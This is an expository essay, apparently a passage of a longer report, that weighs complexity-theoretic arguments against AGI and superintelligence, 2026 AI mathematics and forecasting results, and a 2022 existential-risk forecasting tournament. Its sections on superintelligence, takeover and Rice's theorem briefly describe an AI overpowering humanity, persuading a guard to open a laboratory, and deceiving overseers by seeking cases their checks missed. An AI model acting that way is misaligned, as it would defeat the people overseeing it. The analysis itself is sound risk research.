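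Guerzhoy shows that the proof must contain an error by replacing "AGI" with image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step works as before, because the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. The altered proof would therefore imply that no computer can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, yet a neural network did so in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" the same for judging whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is obviously false.

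Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways, for example by providing perfect data, but may have made it harder in another, since real engineers don't need a method that can learn everything. The real task could therefore be much easier than Dr Ingenia's.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that complexity theory puts no practical bounds on what AI can do because its results are mainly about fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. That is too sweeping for complexity theory as a whole, but it describes this theorem fairly.

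### An example with 20 bits

A small example shows how much structure matters. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits has an answer for each of 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 inputs. Suppose a coin toss decided each answer, so the function has no structure. A learner with 1,000 of the answers knows nothing about the other 1,047,576. It can memorise the 1,000 and guess the rest, so it is right about 50.05% of the time. It would need about 839,000 answers to reach 90%, and each extra input bit doubles that number.

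Now suppose the 20 bits record a picture's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1,048,575, and the answer is "yes" whenever the brightness is above a cut-off near the middle. The learner can put its own cut-off halfway between the brightest "no" and the darkest "yes" among its examples. After 300 random examples, it will almost always classify more than 99% of all inputs correctly.

The second learner succeeds because it assumes a single cut-off. This inductive bias lets it generalise from limited data but would be useless for learning the arbitrary function, as the No Free Lunch theorems imply.

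Perfect-vs-Chance is subtler than the coin-toss function, because in its first case a short program gives all the answers. There the learner mainly lacks time to find the program, not data. About 70,000 examples would almost certainly be enough to rule out every program of up to 1,000 bits that is wrong more than 1% of the time, but a learner that tried them all would have to test more than 10<sup>300</sup> programs. Some codes are similar, in that the rule is short and quick to apply but the output looks random to anyone without the key. Whether machine learning can produce human-like AI depends on whether human behaviour is more like such a code or more like the brightness rule, and the Ingenia Theorem doesn't establish which.

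### What a valid proof would need

Guerzhoy describes several obstacles to repairing van Rooij and colleagues' proof. He does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

The first is to define "human-like", because a mathematician can't prove that a distribution is hard to learn without saying exactly what the distribution is. The proof in the 2024 paper covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, a restriction to which the paper gives some importance. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes far too little, since it still permits distributions full of ungrammatical strings that people would hardly ever produce. The paper doesn't prove that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary, which someone might argue in response. Guerzhoy would find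 such a proof "highly interesting".

A second possibility is to show that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable. Van Rooij and colleagues think that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, including ones whose results look random. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is too limited. If they write down the intermediate steps and the training data include them, learning may become much easier. Without those steps, the task may become artificial, like predicting messages that someone encrypts with a secret, random key used only once. No machine can learn to do this, but other people can't do it either, so it is no obstacle to human-level AI. People may also only carry out algorithms close to ones that already exist as computer code, and an AI could learn those from the code.

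The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of every real learning method to favour some solutions over others. That bias might happen to suit human behaviour, even if a blind search would take impractically long. Convolutional neural networks, for example, are easy to train on photographs because they look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Nobody has proved that researchers can't find an equally good bias for AGI, though it isn't known whether they will.

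Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the problems that computer scientists consider hard are actually easy, or humanity exists because of an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a good argument against the claim that producing human-level minds is intractable for every physical process. It is less effective against the claim that learning from human data is intractable, because evolution had no human examples to imitate. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, so its success doesn't show that engineers can do the same in a few decades.

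The same paper sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they imply, and finds that a surprising number imply a limit on learnability, meaning that a network could represent human-level language but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. Most of the arguments are too vague to prove or refute. Van Rooij and colleagues stated theirs as a theorem, and Guerzhoy credits them for this because it let him find the exact step that fails.

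### The 2026 restatement

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, also published Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat their conclusion without answering the rebuttal in the main text. They treat the 2024 paper as having established that AGI is intractable, and say that the sun will die before machine learning creates AGI. They still describe current systems as decoys that cannot realistically approximate human cognition reliably across domains.

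Most of the article gives other reasons for psychologists to be careful with AI. One is that a method can predict something without explaining it. Radboud University reports the researchers' example of tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they understood what caused them. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but it does not support the theorem. Because tide tables work, someone could accept the comparison and still expect AI to do everything people can do.

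Van Rooij and Guest also point out that nobody has a tractable computational account of any broad human ability, such as reasoning or planning. This would be a serious obstacle if engineers had to understand an ability before reproducing it, but Lillicrap and Kording noted that a short training program can produce a network that recognises objects even though nobody can explain how the network does it.

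### What current models can settle

The Ingenia Theorem is correct as a statement about arbitrary distributions, so tests of AI models can't refute it. They can only count against the conclusions that people draw from it. By November 2026 an AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who took the theorem to mean that machine learning would soon stop producing useful reasoning was wrong. But helping with that proof doesn't show that the AI reasons like a person.

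Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" as nearly the same, but a pocket calculator is far above the human level at arithmetic and nothing like a human. This ambiguity also affects the debate over whether AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes scholars who argue that the intelligent machines Alan Turing envisioned have arrived, "in a form both more alien and more human than anyone imagined". If AGI means a broad range of human-level abilities, and these scholars are right, then machine learning has already done what the 2024 paper called infeasible. If AGI means behaving like a person in every kind of situation, their description of the machines as "alien" supports van Rooij.

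More tests are unlikely to settle the second question. No matter how many situations an AI handles as a person would, a defender of the theorem can say that a more complicated situation will expose it as a decoy. Strange mistakes can show that a particular system is not human-like, but not that every system machine learning could feasibly produce will have the same fault.

### Dangerous AI need not be human-like

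An AI's abilities matter much more for existential risk than its resemblance to humans. An AI might be able to threaten human survival by breaking into computer systems or designing weapons, even if nobody would mistake it for a person.

The two goals differ clearly in games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became much stronger than any human player. It didn't need to learn the distribution of human moves. In AI-by-Learning, though, a strong move that no person would consider counts as a failure. Engineers can train for success directly whenever they can measure it, such as by whether a program wins a game or its proof passes a computer check. So even a sound version of the theorem would not establish a technical plateau, unless only human-like AI could be dangerous, which the 2024 paper doesn't argue. The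 paper also gives no estimate of existential risk.

If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it might even be a reason for more concern. Dewey hoped that AI could learn from human examples and feedback to reason in ways people approve of. If no feasible method can learn even roughly how people behave, learning what they would approve of may also be infeasible. This route to alignment could then fail even if powerful AI could still be built.

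Other impossibility results are also more alarming than reassuring. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists results about unlearnability alongside others about whether people can predict or contain advanced AI. Someone who takes worst-case theorems as a guide to what real machines can learn should also worry about the ones that limit human control. Guerzhoy's question about whether a theorem's hard cases will arise in practice applies to both kinds of result.

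## Whether hard problems would limit a superintelligence

Someone who accepts that people can build AGI may still doubt that any machine could far exceed human ability. On this view, the problems that matter are so hard that extra intelligence helps little, and a superintelligence would be only a slightly better scientist or strategist than a person. If so, AI could reach Cappelen and colleagues' technical plateau at about the human level, and AI would have much more trouble overpowering humanity.

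The writer Ramez Naam gave a numerical version of this argument, in which the work of designing a mind grows with the square of the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could then design one only about 1.4 times as capable as the team (the square root of two), or about 70% as capable as itself. Improvement would slow to a stop instead of accelerating. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern Branwen, points out that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as capable with almost no work. Naam later argued, more carefully, that with a fixed amount of computation, each further gain in intelligence is smaller than the last. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how far above the human level the gains would run out.

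### The difficulty of finding proofs

Mathematics is a good place to test the idea, because people can check whether a proof is correct. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argued that open questions will remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason that they are hard for people. The argument has three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and complexity theory accurately measures how hard it is. The task to measure is deciding, for any given statement, whether it follows from the accepted axioms.
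2. This task has very high complexity.
3. If a task has such high complexity, no computer that people can build and use will be able to handle arbitrary instances of it.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

The second premise is solid. Results from the 1930s imply that no program can correctly determine, for every mathematical statement, whether the usual axioms prove it. Even a very limited part of mathematics can be impractical to decide. In 1930 Mojżesz Presburger found a method for deciding every statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that for some statements of *n* symbols, any such method needs more than 2<sup>2<sup>*cn*</sup></sup> steps, where *c* is a fixed number. If *c* were 0.1 and the theorem already applied at 100 symbols, a statement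 of that length could take more than 10<sup>308</sup> steps.

Dean and Naibo then looked at three successes that seemed to count against their argument. In the 1990s a program settled the Robbins problem, an old question about the axioms of Boolean algebra. In 2016 another program proved that if you colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, three numbers of the same colour will satisfy *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup>. Its proof filled over 200 terabytes. FunSearch, which combined a language model with an evolutionary search, found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496.

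They classed all three as brute force, meaning that a program generates candidates and tests them. The form of the questions also suited this method. A program can prove that an object exists by finding one. It can refute a claim about all whole numbers by finding a counterexample, but it can't prove such a claim by checking numbers one at a time. Many famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, are equivalent to claims of this kind. Dean and Naibo therefore expected AI's influence on mathematics to remain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". They thought a machine might one day solve a high-profile problem, but that this "may still be a long way off".

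### The mathematical record of 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, including the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

On 6 October alone, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech et al. describe as normal for mathematics at this level. They also report that 90 of the results concerned problems on a list of the 500 most important, though an AI compiled the list.

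Any such count depends on which problems it includes. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a popular website between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of them had been solved years earlier. This objection applies less to djbinder's ranking, since many mathematicians would have noticed if anyone had solved a much-discussed problem.

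Dean and Naibo could still be right about the method if the new results came from brute force. Three kinds of evidence suggest that most did not. First, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, the kind of result that a search through cases finds most easily. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

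The computing costs were also small. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of the 372 results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. Ten earlier results cost about $2,000 in total, according to an OpenAI figure quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge. A proof language with 50 symbols has about 10<sup>170</sup> strings of 100 symbols, so a program that finds long proofs this cheaply must search selectively.

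The methods are the most direct evidence. Dean and Naibo said that people usually solve old problems by analogy, by inventing new theories, or by borrowing ideas from unrelated fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from dynamical systems theory. OpenAI's model used this trick to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart", and Sauer called both solutions "deeply creative". This is the kind of borrowing that Dean and Naibo described.

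Worst-case hardness predicted so little partly because the theorems are about arbitrary statements, while mathematicians ask questions that connect with what they already understand, which may make the answers easier to find. Special cases can be much easier than the general problem. For example, a fast way to test whether numbers of the form 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 are prime was known long before anyone had a fast test for all numbers.

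The theorems also limit people as much as machines, so they can't show that machines will stay near the human level. And a program can try to prove a claim about all numbers without checking each one, by searching for a proof, which is finite. Dean and Naibo acknowledged this but expected the search to be impractical. They also distinguished arbitrary questions from natural ones, and called for a theory of "natural case complexity" that would measure the difficulty of the statements mathematicians are likely to care about. They knew of no systematic attempt to develop one.

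Part of the thesis that hard problems would limit a superintelligence still holds, because proof is hard even for a machine that does it better than people. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on only about 9% of them.

Success in mathematics also doesn't translate directly into power. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly. For a trillion data points, its theoretical speed-up would save less than a billionth of the work. Aaronson does expect practical uses once people understand the ideas behind the results.

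### Forecasting and persuasion

A takeover would probably depend more on predicting events and influencing people than on proving theorems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that humans are already close to the limit in both. They attributed this limit to "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody can predict from the available information, rather than to computational complexity.

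Suppose the evidence before an election gives one candidate a 70% chance. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a less skilled one who says 60% scores 0.22. However intelligent a machine is, it can't average better than 0.21 unless it finds more evidence.

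Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. So an AI would not refute either prediction by matching a good team or by beating untrained members of the public.

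Metaculus provides the best recent test. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. But Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

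The tie is the closer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since it involved a team of trained people, and the result is consistent with their view. Two near-ties in a row are what one would expect if both teams were approaching the same ceiling, but two results are too few to rule out coincidence, and the bots caught up very quickly. The Cup is weaker evidence against the prediction than it sounds, because a single contest involves a lot of luck and not all its questions were about geopolitics. If the bots open up a clear lead over the next few rounds, that will be strong evidence against the prediction.

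Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took an online quiz for money while chatting with a persuader who argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding or an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI was more persuasive in both cases, and quiz-takers earned less when it argued for wrong answers.

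The AI did persuade people against their interests, but only small quiz prizes were at stake, and the human persuaders were not trained professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to earlier tests in which people lost little or nothing by giving in. Their prediction about persuasion therefore remains largely untested, and an ethical experiment could hardly test the cases that matter most for existential risk, such as talking a guard into opening a laboratory.

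### Common ground with *AI 2027*

Narayanan and Kapoor are often set against the writers of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. One of its two endings is human extinction. In November 2025 members of the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that:

- until "strong AGI" exists, AI will be a normal technology, but strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be one;
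- AI will soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, yet may still fail regularly at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade;
- AI will be at least as important as the internet;
- alignment is an unsolved problem, and AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems;
- transparency and outside audits help, and governments need people who can follow what AI companies are doing;
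- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

By strong AGI they meant, roughly, a system that could really replace people across intellectual work. The agreement about strong AGI is the most revealing item on the list, because Narayanan and Kapoor would have less reason to treat it as abnormal if they believed that hard problems keep every machine near the human level in everything that matters. Their optimism appears to rest more on how long it will take to build and deploy such systems, and on people's ability to keep control in the meantime. A ceiling on forecasting and persuasion makes their position easier to defend, but they could drop that claim and still disagree with the other side.

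### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) have a more radical reason for confidence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* restates the argument of their earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed range of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what a mind does. Faster computers would not help, because they would still lack an adequate model to run.

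The formal part of their argument concerns *ergodic* processes, in which the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel ones. They use a gamble to illustrate a non-ergodic process. Each round, a fair coin toss multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6. These average 1.05, so a large crowd of players gains 5% a round on average. But a typical player wins as often as they lose, which multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have over $13,000 on average because a few have won enormous amounts, but the typical player has about 50 cents.

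Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and the world around it are non-ergodic too. Machine learning relies on new cases resembling the training data, so a system that did well on past data may not keep doing well if the world keeps changing.

That is true, but people have no such guarantee either. They also learn from the past in a changing world, and they manage with imperfect knowledge. A non-ergodic process can still be handled. Someone who understands the gamble can stake only a quarter of their money each round and will then typically grow richer. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. They may be right, but then the impossibility must come from more than non-ergodicity.

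One reply to them is that the brain is a physical system, and a powerful enough computer could in principle simulate any physical system. They answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the exact state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain, but few AI developers are trying to do that.

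William Rapaport, an AI researcher at the same university as Smith, made this central to his criticism of Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes emulating a process, which means reproducing its inner steps, from simulating it, which only requires the same results. He argues that AGI needs only to simulate intelligence, and only well enough to fall somewhere in the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith demand mathematical proof that a self-driving car is reliable. Rapaport replies that human drivers are not perfect either, and that the car should be judged by whether it has fewer serious accidents.

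Rapaport also argues that the book shows at most that AGI is impossible with current mathematics. The book says that complex systems don't fit any "known type" of model, so a new type might fit them. It also comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively, which makes its conclusion look stronger than it is. But the experts on complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite describe such systems as algorithmic.

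The 2026 paper accepts that partial models can work, and gives language models' handling of syntax as an example, but maintains that no program can capture the mind's "total behaviour". This doesn't answer Rapaport, who never thought that AGI had to capture all of the mind's behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. This is a good reason to distrust high scores on old public tests, but memorisation can't explain a proof of a previously unproved conjecture.

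### Imperfect methods and small advantages

Gwern's essay reconstructs the general argument from complexity as a series of steps. Most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes, so agents can solve only small instances of them. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals and gain slightly greater rewards, which will make little difference in the long term. Gwern thinks nearly every step is false or doubtful.

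The theorems about hard problems are usually about exact answers in the worst case, but an agent can often make do with an approximate answer. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, for example, software found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also use methods that are right with high probability, or exploit the special structure of its own problem.

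A superintelligence could sometimes avoid a hard problem altogether. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow barcodes on the floor. The US National Security Agency has read encrypted messages by planting bugs in hardware and stealing keys, without breaking the underlying mathematics. The NSA example weakens the hope that hard problems will hold back a hostile AI, because a system's security depends on the easiest way in.

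Complexity classes also ignore how fast a particular machine is. Two agents can face the same exponential growth in difficulty, yet one can solve much larger problems than the other before they become impractical. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, since they would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

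Gwern is less convincing on how much extra hardware would help. If the computing power needed to solve a problem doubles with each unit of size, a million times more computing power adds only 20 units, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. An agent that could manage size 100 would then manage 120. If the computing power needed grows with the square of the size, the same hardware takes the agent from 100 to 100,000. So exponential problems with no shortcuts do limit a superintelligence, but it is unclear how many of the problems that matter for gaining power are like that.

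Small advantages can still have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. Under the standard formula, ignoring draws, the program should win about 94% of their games and have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. An investor with an edge of 1% a year can also become enormously rich if the edge lasts. Human brains seem to show diminishing returns as well. They have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and nobody knows how to say whether people are 113 times as clever, but people control the planet.

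AI has advantages that don't depend on solving harder problems. A Go champion needs many years of training, but a Go program can be copied to a million computers within a day. In the same way, a million copies of an AI engineer with only human-level ability would be a formidable workforce.

How well these arguments apply depends on the kind of contest. In chess, a slightly better player gets dozens of chances per game to use the advantage, and nothing is left to luck. A coup or a war might happen only once, with bad information and plenty of luck, so slightly better judgement might make little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about irreducible error still applies here, since no heuristic can extract information that isn't there. Gwern's essay refutes the claim that complexity theory puts a low limit on AI, but it doesn't establish how high the limit is. Gwern concedes that establishing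 one would take a far more detailed analysis of particular tasks and their consequences.

### Rice's theorem and the assurance of safety

Hard problems also limit the people trying to control AI. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

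Suppose someone claims to have a perfect checker that can tell whether any given program will ever launch a missile. We could use it as follows:

1. Take any program *P* that has no access to missiles.
2. Write a new program that runs *P* and, if *P* ever finishes, launches a missile.
3. Ask the checker about the new program. It launches a missile exactly when *P* finishes, so the answer tells us whether *P* finishes.

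But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so the perfect checker cannot exist. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses essentially this reasoning to argue that no algorithm can reliably stop an arbitrary superintelligence from causing harm. Roman Yampolskiy relies on similar limits to argue that advanced AI is uncontrollable.

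The objections to Dean and Naibo apply here too. Developers only have to judge the program they intend to run, not every possible program. They can design it so that its safety is easy to prove, and refuse to run anything that a checker can't verify as safe. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, but it is consistent with Rice's theorem. A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle a checker could examine every state the computer might enter. In practice this is infeasible without shortcuts, since just 1,000 bits of memory have about 10<sup>301</sup> possible states.

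Still, worst cases matter more for safety than for ability. OpenAI's model stunned mathematicians by making progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. A safety check that worked 9% of the time would be inadequate, and even 99.9% might not be enough if the remaining failures could be fatal. A capable AI can work on the problems it is good at and ignore the rest, but its overseers can't choose which situations it will meet. An AI trying to deceive them would also look for cases their checks had missed.

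The belief that some problems are hopelessly hard can lower a person's estimate of what AI will be able to do, or raise their estimate of the chance that it escapes control. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for verifying how every possible program will behave, but it doesn't prove that the second effect is larger. Engineers run aircraft and power stations safely without such a method, by keeping designs simple, testing them and limiting the damage when something fails. But current AI models are much harder to inspect than the software in those systems.

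## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its results by 2025

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people with different kinds of expertise for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and paid them to try to persuade each other. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but this must be a slip, since the same post reports answers from 88 superforecasters to a single question.

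The experts were not a representative sample. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement takes existential risk very seriously. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), met only some of the participants but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

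### How the tournament worked

The participants debated 59 questions, some about events two years away and others about 2050 or 2100. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.
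3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. The merged teams saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams and made their final revisions.

The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. It also rewarded participants for persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

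### Scoring a forecast about 2100

A prize paid in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. Humanity's survival to 2100 would also reveal little about whose forecast was better. If one person gave extinction a 3% chance and another gave it 0.38%, survival would favour the second person by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03.

The institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions whose answers nobody can check. In its original form, organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups, and each forecaster earns more by coming closer to the other group's median.

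In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does careful work, they will lose by giving a lazy answer, so their best strategy is to do the work too and report what they find.

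The method gives forecasters a reason to ignore evidence that they think others will miss. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Larger teams don't help a forecaster who has a good argument that everybody has heard and most people wrongly reject.

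In a randomised experiment, forecasters who used reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters whose rewards depended on real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try hard. But it used questions whose answers the researchers could check, so it doesn't show that people who try hard can make accurate forecasts a century ahead.

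The tournament also used the method differently, asking participants for their own estimates and, separately, for predictions of the superforecasters' and experts' estimates. The organisers rewarded accurate predictions of others' estimates, so they still had to trust participants to report their own views honestly.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

For the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians for the risk from AI:

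| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2030 at 200 times the superforecasters' estimate, but the ratio was only about eight for 2100. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4%) but less likely to cause extinction (0.074%). When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the superforecasters' low estimates.

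The definition of extinction leaves out permanent disempowerment, so these figures are not quite p(doom). Several teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes or the two million people of the Sahara. Someone could accept that argument, expect AI to take permanent control of the world, and still put the probability of extinction well below 1%.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how one asks for them. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities or had already thought about the risks.

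### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after four months of debate, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their estimates.

The format may be partly to blame. McCluskey thought the organisers spread the debate too thinly, and would have preferred to focus on cruxes such as how suddenly AI would pass the human level. Other participants complained of slow replies and hastily written notes. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Many teams must therefore have lost people who could have explained the case for concern.

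The 2025 article suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were. These results fit this explanation, but they also fit an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only after it passes some threshold.

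A survey after the tournament gives some evidence about whether participants disagreed about extinction risk because they disagreed about the feasibility of AGI. It asked them to suppose that AGI, meaning roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour completely, would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters had given this only a 13% chance. Among the people who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% under this assumption, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. Much of the disagreement therefore appears to be about when AGI will arrive and how long it would then take to cause extinction, but a gap remained even when both groups assumed AGI.

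The apparent increase may come from a change in the question. As Hadshar quotes it, the survey asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. In the main tournament, the superforecasters had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1% and the experts at 6%, the same figures they gave when supposing AGI.

### What the participants got right and wrong

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an accuracy study of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by the middle of that year. The total of 172 apparently counts each date as a separate question. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse.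 Their typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

Both groups underestimated AI. The study compared the probabilities that they had given to four results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
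| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Yudkowsky and Christiano forecast nearly the same event, and the result favours Yudkowsky by a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios for all four tournament results gives about 65, but this assumes the results are independent. A single mistake about how quickly language models would improve could have produced all four surprises.

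The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only in AI.

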